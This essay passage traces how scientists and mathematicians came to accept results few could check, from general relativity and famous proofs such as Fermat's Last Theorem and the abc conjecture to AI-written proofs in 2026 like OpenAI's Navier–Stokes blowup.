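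The committee had asked one of its members, Allvar Gullstrand, to assess the theory. Gullstrand, an eye specialist who had won a Nobel prize for work on the optics of the eye, worked through the mathematics. He found a solution of the field equations for the space around the Sun, thought it was a rival to Schwarzschild's, and counted this against the theory. About a decade later, Lemaître showed that it was Schwarzschild's solution in different coordinates. Gullstrand had reached the wrong answer by checking for himself, whereas Thomson had reached the right one by trusting people who knew more than he did. This is only one comparison, but it shows that someone who learns part of a difficult theory can judge it less accurately than someone who relies on experts.

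### What persuaded whom

*Why was Relativity Accepted?*, by the historian Stephen Brush (1999), draws on studies of many countries to describe how scientists came to accept relativity in three stages. First, a few leading physicists, Max Planck above all, adopted special relativity because they found it elegant and it made the laws of nature the same for all observers. Their enthusiasm then persuaded others to try the theory on their own problems. Finally, the eclipse results forced everybody to take general relativity seriously.

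Brush (2010) finds that the eclipse was better at getting scientists to take general relativity seriously than at getting them to believe it. In the early 1920s, most physicists who wrote about the evidence gave about equal weight to the bending of light, which the theory had predicted, and Mercury's orbit, which they already knew about. Over the following decades, experts came to think Mercury was the stronger evidence. Theorists had already spent some sixty years failing to explain its orbit in any other plausible way. The bending of light was new, so somebody might still come up with another explanation. It took about ten years before Trumpler could plausibly claim that no other theory accounted for it. Brush compares explaining known facts to a detective story, in which several theories have already failed and one that fits all the clues may win quick acceptance.

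The tests often mattered least to the people who understood the theory best. Einstein told a student that if the eclipse observations had contradicted the theory, he would have been sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Eddington said that, left to himself, he would not have planned the eclipse expeditions. The physicist Paul Dirac first took an interest in relativity because of the evidence that Eddington publicised after the war, but later said that even a well-established discrepancy would not persuade him that such a beautiful theory was basically wrong. This kind of confidence doesn't help people who can't see the theory's beauty, and its resistance to contrary evidence is a little alarming even in people who can.

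People may also have accepted general relativity because it almost always gives the same answer as Newton's theory. De Sitter argued that, because of this agreement, nearly all the evidence for Newton's theory also supports Einstein's. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the corrections are on the order of one part in a hundred million. An astronomer who accepted general relativity on trust could therefore go on calculating almost everything as before, and would lose little if the theory turned out to be wrong. The reasons Brush tabulates do not include this one, but people may not think to mention that a new theory hardly changes their work.

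His table offers limited evidence. It covers 191 scientists, mathematicians and textbook authors in nine countries, of whom 137 accepted relativity and 54 remained opposed. The historians he relied on gave reasons for only 26 of the supporters, and often did not distinguish the special theory from the general. Of those 26, seven were attracted by the mathematics and six by the hope of a unified physics. Six more cited the Michelson–Morley experiment, a failed attempt to detect the Earth's motion through space, which bears only on special relativity. Two cited Mercury's orbit. Only one cited the bending of light, although the historians name it as a general reason in three countries.

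Jeffrey Crelinsten has studied the American astronomers in detail. According to Brush's account of his findings, Campbell and his colleague Charles St. John, who measured the redshift at Mount Wilson, did not understand general relativity and were sceptical of it at first. They had the equipment to test it, and their own observations persuaded them. They then had to defend their results and their observatories' reputations against Einstein's critics, some of whom were openly antisemitic. By the end of the 1920s, the California astronomers were insisting that the theory had to be right because it had passed every test, although they still couldn't master its mathematics. Crelinsten thinks Campbell's 1923 announcement was the turning point, but mainly because it hardened opinions people already held.

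Trust in Eddington therefore better explains why many people listened in 1919 than why they stayed convinced. The Californians could check his claim with their own telescopes, and everyone else could see that they had. People who could follow the theory did not always accept it. Crelinsten finds that, before 1930, most of the American astronomers capable of working with general relativity opposed it, with Trumpler and Henry Norris Russell of Princeton as the notable exceptions. In Britain, according to Warwick, most physicists after 1919 could not have derived the three famous predictions from Einstein's equations, and Brush adds that most still can't.

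## How have proofs that few could follow been judged?

Astronomers who could not follow Einstein's mathematics could still test his theory by photographing the stars near the Sun. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging a mathematical proof. They can try the theorem on examples, and one counterexample would disprove it, but no number of successes proves a statement about infinitely many cases. Somebody has to check the argument itself. This took between two years and several decades for five of the six famous proofs below, and it has not yet settled the sixth.

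| Result | Announced | Who went through the argument | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | A few checkers, in part only | A simpler proof (1997), then a formal one (2005) |
| Finite simple groups | Early 1980s | Specialists, each in their own area | A new proof of a missing case (2004) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1993 | Several referees, who found a gap within months | A repair (1994), published in 1995 |
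| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Twelve referees over four years | A formal proof (2014) |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2002–03 | Three teams over about three years | Their full written accounts (2006) |
| abc conjecture | 2012 | Colleagues in Kyoto and a few outsiders | Nothing yet |

### Authors who answered questions

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years, almost entirely alone, and announced a proof at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge in June 1993. Earlier mathematicians had shown that any solution would produce an elliptic curve (a curve with an equation like y² = x³ + ax + b) that lacked a property called modularity. Wiles set out to prove that all curves of the relevant type have this property, which would mean that neither that curve nor the solution could exist.

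Several referees divided up Wiles's manuscript. According to the AI company Anthropic's history of the theorem, about two months in, his Princeton colleague Nick Katz, one of the referees, asked him a question that exposed a serious gap. Katz had not noticed the problem when he attended a graduate course in which Wiles tried out the calculations. He found it that summer by reading line by line and sending Wiles a question whenever he got stuck.

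The gap was in a step that limited the size of a certain algebraic object. Wiles tried for a year to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He had almost given up when he saw that an approach he had abandoned would supply the missing step. The two papers, published in May 1995, total 129 pages. Within about six years, Taylor and three others had extended the method to every elliptic curve with rational coefficients, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

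In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of copies of its Claude model had written in 11 days. It changed few minds about whether Wiles was right. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to produce such a proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9 per cent and says most number theorists put it at 100. He wrote that the formal proof "adds nothing" to the mathematics.

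Grigori Perelman left his readers more to work out. In three preprints of 2002 and 2003, 68 pages in all, he set out the key arguments for the Poincaré conjecture, which is that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere. Richard Hamilton had proposed letting the curvature of such a space even itself out, much as heat spreads through a metal bar, until the space became round. But parts of the space could pinch into thin necks first. Perelman showed how to control the necks, cut them and continue the process. He never sent the preprints to a journal, and Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) call them "highly condensed" in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*.

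Perelman did answer questions at first, lecturing on the proof at several American universities in April 2003 and replying to e-mails about it. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote the argument out: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. Their accounts total about a thousand pages. Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, but Perelman's own methods were enough to correct them all. There was an ugly quarrel over how much credit Cao and Zhu deserved, but it did not concern whether the proof worked.

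By 2006, when Perelman declined a Fields Medal, he had largely withdrawn from mathematics. His withdrawal no longer mattered much for the proof, because six other people could explain it.

Zhang and colleagues completed a Lean formalisation in the autumn of 2026, following Morgan and Tian's book rather than the preprints. Progress was slow at first and sped up only after mathematicians and engineers had broken the proof into 90 intermediate statements that people could review separately. When an AI system failed to formalise one background theorem, a mathematician had to reorganise the proof before the system could finish it. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also followed an exposition, by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, so in both cases the AI systems started from a version that mathematicians had written for other mathematicians.

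### A theorem with about a hundred authors

The classification of finite simple groups has about a hundred authors, so there was no single author to question. A group is, roughly, all the symmetries of something. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than ten thousand pages across several hundred papers.

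In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Buzzard says that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. "Nobody understands the whole thing," he says. "And that's fine." But this arrangement can go wrong, as it did in the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither completed nor published.

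Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved this case by a new route, in a work of more than 1,200 pages published in 2004. Aschbacher said that year that he would have called the classification a theorem twenty years earlier. Ten years earlier he often still called it one, although he knew by then that it wasn't, and in 2004 he believed it was a theorem again.

For about twenty years mathematicians used a result that had no complete proof, and for part of that time hardly anyone realised. The damage was small because the missing part was one identifiable case, which two people could work on without redoing the rest. Aschbacher has argued that a ten-thousand-page proof must contain other mistakes, but that each is very likely to be easy to repair. The theorem can also be tested in a way a little like the eclipse test of relativity. A twenty-seventh exception would refute it, and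 none has turned up in decades of work on finite groups.

One part of the classification has been checked by computer. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every group with an odd number of elements breaks down into the simplest kind of building block. A team under the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of this in 2012, after six years. The rest still depends on the small number of people who understand it, and Gorenstein died in 1992. His collaborators Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon have been rewriting the proof in a series of books that began to appear in 1994. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes work towards formalising the classification in Lean and thanks Lyons and Solomon for their advice. If nobody younger learns the proof in time, no one will be left who understands it.

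### Proofs too long to survey

The proof of the four colour theorem rests on a fairly simple idea. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of the configurations, or arrangements of countries, that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken listed at the University of Illinois. They used a computer to show that if a map containing one of these configurations needs five colours, some smaller map does too. The smallest map therefore cannot exist, so no map needs five colours.

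In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and check it, and no person could do this for the computer's part. He thought mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment, so either the theorem had no proof in the traditional sense or the meaning of "proof" had changed.

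Tymoczko compared relying on a computer in a proof to a story about a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. At first Simon's colleagues can check his proofs, but later they can't, and they begin to accept steps whose only justification is that Simon says so. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form and was only as good as the evidence that the computer was reliable. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied the next year that surveying is a way of finding out whether something is a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had changed how mathematicians check proofs but not what a proof is.

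Teller's reply seems right, but people still need some way to check whether a proof is correct. The part done by hand, hundreds of pages of diagrams, gave at least as much trouble as the part done by computer. In the early 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40 per cent of it and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the whole proof in the 1990s, but gave up and wrote their own. Theirs used the same strategy and still needed a computer, but it reduced the list to 633 configurations. Gonthier had a formal proof by 2005.

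Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had unusually patient readers. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson finished the proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, told Hales that the referees never would, because they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

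Hales wasn't satisfied with 99 per cent certainty. In 2003 he had started a project to produce a formal proof, which meant first reorganising the original argument and correcting mistakes in it. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014. The original proof had a cooperative author and able referees, but checking it took more work than twelve people could manage, and software was able to do the rest.

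### A proof still in dispute

The abc conjecture is about the equation a + b = c, where the three whole numbers have no common factor. An example is 3 + 125 = 128. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the only primes that divide any of these numbers are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30. In most examples this product is larger than c, but here it is much smaller. Under the conjecture, such exceptions are rare in the sense that, for any exponent greater than 1, c is larger than the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

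In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They use his own theory, called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The published version runs to about 700 pages and relies on a great deal of his earlier work. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by terse "proofs" stating that the result follows from the definitions, and reports that Mochizuki refused to travel abroad to explain them. Colleagues wrote surveys, and international workshops began in 2015. But according to Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians examining the theory using Lean, many outside experts still could not tell where the key steps were or what they would have to check.

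Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified version of his strategy. Raising numbers to a power N respects multiplication, because (xy)^N = x^N y^N, but it does not respect addition. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and glues them together with a map of this kind, so that multiplication matches on the two sides and addition does not. He measures size by "height", which works like a logarithm, so the map multiplies a height h by N. Suppose he can show that the two heights nevertheless agree up to some small error C. Then

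N·h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1)

In the full argument, h is the height of an elliptic curve, and a limit on such heights leads to the abc conjecture. The argument depends on whether the two heights are comparable.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, went to Kyoto in March 2018 and spent several days discussing this with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the proof fails in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where it compares the sizes. The theory measures sizes on several copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of these copies and followed two routes through it that ought to agree. One route leaves sizes unchanged, and the other multiplies them by

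(1² + 2² + … + m²)/m

where m is a whole number that the theory needs to be able to make large. When m is 10 this is already 38.5. Anyone who allows for a factor of this size gets an inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture. Mochizuki replied that they had treated as identical several objects that his theory keeps apart.

A journal that Mochizuki edited published the papers in 2021. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) notes that the other editors said he took no part in the decision. Publication usually reassures outsiders because they assume that the referees understood the paper, but here it persuaded few of them. In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most specialists still regard the conjecture as open, and hardly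 any will talk about the dispute.

Project LANA has done the most to make the disagreement precise. Its five core members include Hoshi, who attended the 2018 meeting, and Johan Commelin, who had led the formal checking of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. The members spent 2025 trying to restate the disputed passage clearly enough for Lean. They agree with Scholze and Stix that the two routes give different answers and that correcting for the difference would ruin the inequality. But they do not think this refutes Mochizuki, because they read his argument as comparing two sizes on the same side of the gluing, not across it.

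Project LANA says the argument needs two quite different constructions to give the same result for at least one permitted choice of data. Mochizuki calls the two ways of calculating "tautologically equivalent". The group has no proof of this, but it does not think the claim is obviously false. Some of Mochizuki's explanations lose their meaning when the group tries to make them exact. For instance, he says that certain objects are "linked", which seems to mean that one can be matched with the other. But any two objects of that kind can be matched, so the word as it stands does not distinguish these objects from others of that kind.

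In early 2026 the two sides began to exchange Lean code. Adam Topaz, another core member, wrote a skeleton of the argument up to the disputed point, and Mochizuki's group wrote code meant to fill the gap. In April Mochizuki claimed that this code recorded the logic of the final part of the theory "in a nonnegatable fashion", but acknowledged that it was still skeletal and that his group was early in the first of five stages. Project LANA welcomed the code but found that many parts of it were still black boxes, and thinks the difficulty remains. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from what the black boxes are assumed to contain, but this doesn't verify the disputed step if it is inside one of them.

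The group published its own code and an interim report in July 2026. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) states that the group is still suspending judgement and cannot say whether the gap is in the mathematics or in its members' understanding. Many members think the original papers contain no proof that anyone could formalise, but not all of them agree.

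### Who else can explain it?

Mochizuki's proof is still disputed even though he has discussed it with his critics. He turns down interviews, but he spent days with Scholze and Stix, wrote a long reply to them, and now answers Project LANA's questions. Perelman answered questions for only a short time, yet the people who questioned him could then write out the argument themselves. Mochizuki has tended to tell doubters that they must first study the four papers in detail, and most of those who say they have understood the papers are still people close to him.

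Joshi, the best-known outsider to have rebuilt Mochizuki's theory, disagrees with him about what it requires. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) claims to have answered all of Scholze and Stix's objections and to have established the abc conjecture by combining his own papers with Mochizuki's. He also says that Mochizuki's papers leave out something essential, which Mochizuki has twice told him is irrelevant. The three accounts of Perelman's proof supported it because they were worked out separately and all arrived at a proof that followed his plan. Joshi's version can't support Mochizuki's in the same way while each of them rejects part of what the other says.

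A proof is also easier to judge when readers can test one part without mastering the rest. Katz could question a single step in Wiles's manuscript, and Aschbacher and Smith could work on the quasithin groups separately. The argument from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 is short, but Project LANA had to learn a good deal of the first three papers before it could ask a precise question about that argument, and even then it took much of the background on trust. A short gap can be as hard to judge as a long proof if only people who have absorbed the whole theory can understand its terms.

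These six results are unusually famous, so they attract more readers than most proofs do. Mason's unfinished manuscript went unexamined for years, even though a famous theorem depended on it. Most new theorems get one or two referees, who have other work and would not spend four years checking a proof.

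## Can mathematicians follow the proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026?

Mathematicians can now follow the most famous of these proofs, but it took weeks and much rewriting. There is much less evidence that they can follow the hundreds of others that came out a month later.

The famous proof is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. With the units chosen to keep it simple, the main equation is

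f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − Δu

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The last term, Δu, represents viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that nobody can squeeze the fluid into a smaller volume. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always do so, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. They call the second possibility a blowup.

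OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that a blowup can happen, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest and the fluid's speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each, and its rules allow an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the proof, if it holds up, is the most important yet from an AI model by a significant margin.

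OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Its researchers set some groups of AI agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't always. Nearly 100 agents first found a blowup in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that the researchers also passed key ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

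During the search, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 700 years to read it all. The search is therefore opaque in Humphreys's sense, and will probably remain so. But mathematicians can read the resulting 166-page paper if they need to.

### The first readers

"The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), two weeks after the announcement. He complained that it did not indicate which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas might be useful elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

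Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He had reason to be annoyed, because he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. He suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, which OpenAI denies. But Maynard and Gómez-Serrano made much the same complaint, and Buckmaster said the papers that he and Alpöge had rushed out in response were not well written either, although "at least the introduction has all the key ideas".

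Most of the mathematicians NPR spoke to believed OpenAI's result but could not say why it was true. They believed it because the Lean version of the proof had passed its check, although the paper and the code do not match exactly.

### How the blowup works

Before the end of September, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, had rewritten the first half of the proof for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs the main flow. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) followed in November and covers the second half of the proof, explaining how to correct that flow.

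It is easy to make a fluid blow up, meaning its speed becomes infinite, if you can use any force you like. You can choose a motion that blows up and put it into the right side of the equation above, which gives the force you need. This force normally becomes infinite too. The difficulty is to find a motion that blows up while the force that produces it stays smooth, as the prize requires.

OpenAI's motion is a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks towards a point. When its width is λ, its length is about λ^(1−δ) and its speed about λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a fixed number smaller than 1/200. The energy depends on the square of the speed multiplied by the volume, which comes to roughly

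λ^(−2−2δ) × λ^(3−δ) = λ^(1−3δ)

As λ falls to zero, the speed grows without limit but the energy in the shrinking region falls to zero, so the fluid can become infinitely fast without infinite energy.

The vortex needs almost no outside force in its core or in the fluid around it, but the equation does not balance in a ring between them. The main flow does not carry enough momentum across this ring for the fluid there to move as designed. An outside force could make up the shortfall, but it would have to become infinite as the vortex shrank.

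OpenAI's proof makes up the shortfall with small, rapid oscillations instead. An oscillation alternately pushes fluid outwards and inwards, so on average it moves no fluid across the ring. But if the fluid going out is spinning slightly faster than the fluid coming in, the oscillation carries spin outwards. People in a line move water similarly when they pass full buckets one way and empty ones back. This works mathematically because cos x averages to zero, but cos² x, which appears when two parts of the motion rise and fall together, averages to one half.

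The vortex has to sustain the oscillations by itself, because most other oscillations would need a large outside force of their own. The proof therefore builds an instability into the vortex. In the ring, neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, and this shear amplifies an oscillation of the right shape. Viscosity then damps it. Each oscillation grows and dies away in a short burst, which Lei and Ren call a pulse, and finer pulses take over as the vortex shrinks.

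The momentum a pulse carries depends on the square of its strength, so making the pulse stronger cannot reverse the direction in which the momentum flows. Two families of pulses can supply momentum flow only in directions that lie between their own. The vortex has a complicated shape partly because the momentum flow missing from the ring has to lie within that range everywhere.

The first pulses cancel the worst of the force but leave smaller errors, which further pulses correct. Suppose a pulse of strength 10 has an effect of 100. Changing its strength to 10.1 makes the effect 102.01, and changing it to 9.9 makes it 98.01. A change of 0.1 in strength can raise or lower the effect by about 2, with an error of only 0.01. Repeating the corrections leaves a force that fades faster than any power of λ, which makes it smooth through the moment of blowup. All the pulses stay inside the ring, and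 the fluid just outside it still becomes infinitely fast.

This explanation leaves out nearly all the work, but it partly meets de Regt's test. Someone who follows it can see, without calculating, that the method would fail if the whole ring turned like a solid wheel, because the layers would not slide past each other and nothing would amplify the pulses.

### Rewriting the proof and using it

Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution in their two papers, which together run to at least 280 pages, but they changed more than the wording of OpenAI's proof. They added a simpler model of the vortex's core to show why it has the properties it needs. In the second half, their first pulses match all of the missing momentum, whereas OpenAI's match only the largest part. They also calculate the pressure once in each round of corrections and skip some of the original's intermediate calculations.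 It would have been hard to know which steps could be changed without understanding the proof.

By late October, seven weeks after the announcement, the mathematician Scott Armstrong relayed that several other groups had grasped the main idea, and he judged that it was not beyond human understanding. Lei and Ren's papers are better evidence, because anyone can read them and see what the two understood.

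Some mathematicians put the result to use even sooner. In the month of the announcement, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, showed how to put a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup into any smooth flow. They first still the fluid in a small region, so that the copy and the original flow cannot affect each other. If they make the copy m times smaller, a standard scaling calculation multiplies the size of its force by

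m^(s − 1/2)

where s sets how heavily the measure of size counts fine detail. When s is less than ½, they can make the extra force as small as they like by shrinking the copy enough. Forces that cause blowups are therefore extremely common on such a measure, since there is one as close as you like to any smooth force acting on a fluid at rest.

That is a consequence of OpenAI's theorem, but it is weak evidence that anyone understood the proof. To shrink the blowup and move it, Cao and colleagues mainly needed to know that it occupies a limited region and has a smooth force, and they did not need to know how the pulses work.

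### A blowup without an outside force

Scientific American explains that most experts omit the outside force when they state the Navier–Stokes problem, because they assumed it would not affect whether a blowup happens. OpenAI's proof depends on the force, so it left open the version without the force, which many experts had in mind.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper, written with a lot of help from AI, which claims a blowup with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger solution than OpenAI's. The paper would have been bigger news if Alpöge had not announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

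Tao could describe the strategy within hours (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The team used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that a true solution lies close to it. In a simpler argument of this kind, 1.41² is slightly less than 2 and 1.42² is slightly more, so some number between 1.41 and 1.42 has a square of exactly 2, even though nobody can write out all its digits.

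Tao says this was one of the paths people expected a proof to take. Earlier work also helps explain the repeating pattern. Lei and Ren describe theorems that rule out large classes of unforced flows that shrink while keeping exactly the same shape. A flow that changes shape, returning to its original shape only at intervals, avoids the most direct form of that obstacle.

But outsiders could not finish checking the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the team had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, and nobody outside the team had checked the result. The file was still missing on 25 November, when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared. Tao called the paper "technically human-readable" but thought it needed more work before it would count as a proper, professionally written proof.

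In September, OpenAI published a proof that a computer could check but few people could explain. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof is almost the reverse, because experts could explain its plan immediately but nobody besides those two could fully check it. There may also be no deeper explanation for their approximate flow than that the numbers work, as with Cole's factors. There may be nothing more to understand than how to find such a flow and why a true one must be nearby.

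### Hundreds of papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, nearly all written by an unnamed internal model. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes the release in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). Some accounts give 719 manuscripts, probably because OpenAI soon withdrew three.

OpenAI said that it had formalised 300 of the main results in Lean. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, puts this at about 42 per cent of the manuscripts. The 300 results could cover about 81 per cent of the problems if each answers a different one. Several mathematicians found it hard to match the formal statements to the claims in the papers, so even the larger figure would not show how much of the release is reliable.

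The rest needed checking. By the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) and patched 14 others. These figures come from Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article about one of the problems in the release. Lee writes that some of the mistakes in the amended papers invalidated their results. A senior colleague who had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

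The result that mattered most to computer scientists was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point must get one of a fixed set of labels. Each link has a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling obeys all the rules, you can find it easily by choosing a label for one point, following the rules to all the others, and starting again with a different label if you reach a contradiction.

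That method fails when even the best labelling breaks a few rules. Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, it is then very hard to tell a network where some labelling obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where no labelling obeys even 1 per cent. "Very hard" means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the conjecture is true, it is just as hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do on many practical problems, such as finding a good way to divide a network in two.

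Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been working towards a proof for many years. The day after the release, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She had written to him that the proof felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Much of it was unclear or made no sense to her, and it mentioned a lot of earlier work without the discussion she wanted. Aaronson was still fairly sure it was a proof, because it had a Lean certificate. He thought that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release.

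An expert's first evening with a paper is too short a test of whether people can understand it. Even Katz needed weeks to find the gap in Wiles's proof. But Moshkovitz was about as well prepared as a reader could be, so her trouble did not come from being new to the subject.

A human proof of a related result is a useful comparison. On 11 September Dor Minzer, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard that OpenAI might have proved the conjecture. He and two graduate students had already proved a weaker version, in which up to four labels at one end of a link can go with the same label at the other. On 14 September they posted a 95-page paper. They noted on the first page that the mathematics was complete but that they were not yet satisfied with the writing. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the race.

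So this paper was unpolished too, but its authors knew which parts needed more work, and other mathematicians could ask them about it. OpenAI's proof of the stronger result had no such authors. On 23 October, Huxiu still reported that mathematicians had not fully confirmed OpenAI's results.

### Bad writing, length or foreign ideas?

Nearly everyone who tried to read these papers complained that they were badly written, including people who thought the results were correct and important. Brendan Hassett of Brown, for example, said that the write-up he knew best in the October release made little sense on a quick read. Lei and Ren were able to explain the Navier–Stokes proof without changing its argument, which is evidence that better writing helped.

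Length was a smaller problem for that proof. At 166 pages, it is not much longer than the two papers that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lei and Ren made it easier to follow partly by making it longer, as others had done with Perelman's preprints. The October release is hard to follow because it contains so many papers, although specialists can divide them by field. Length is the main obstacle to reading Alpöge's Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code.

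There is little evidence so far that these proofs rest on ideas too foreign for experts to grasp. Lei and Ren trace most parts of the Navier–Stokes construction to earlier research. The condition that lets the pulses grow matches one that Leibovich and Stewartson had found for instability in column-shaped vortices. The construction also uses fast oscillations to supply a missing flow of momentum, which is central to convex integration, a method already familiar to researchers who study fluid equations. OpenAI's pulses can be chosen less freely than the oscillations in convex integration because they also have to obey the motion of the vortex around them.

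Buckmaster and Alpöge's earlier work on the forced Euler equations used a different known approach, developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the slower motion in their solution amplifies the finer waves, but the waves have little effect on the slower motion in return. In OpenAI's proof, the purpose of the pulses is to produce that return effect. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the Euler work to Tao over the phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

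Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford thinks that the October results also come from existing techniques, used in ingenious ways. He may be right, but he spoke within days of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proofs. The proofs that people have explained so far were also probably the easiest to explain. A foreign idea would at first look much like bad writing, so Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof does not show whether the ideas or the writing gave her trouble.

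A result that OpenAI announced in late October may be a better test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the company claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must, in the worst cases, grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI says it has a faster method. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999, are to lead a group with Ryan Williams to check and explain the proof. Most computer scientists believed the hypothesis, whereas mathematicians had spent years looking for a blowup in the equations of fluids, so a correct disproof is more likely to contain an idea that the experts had missed.

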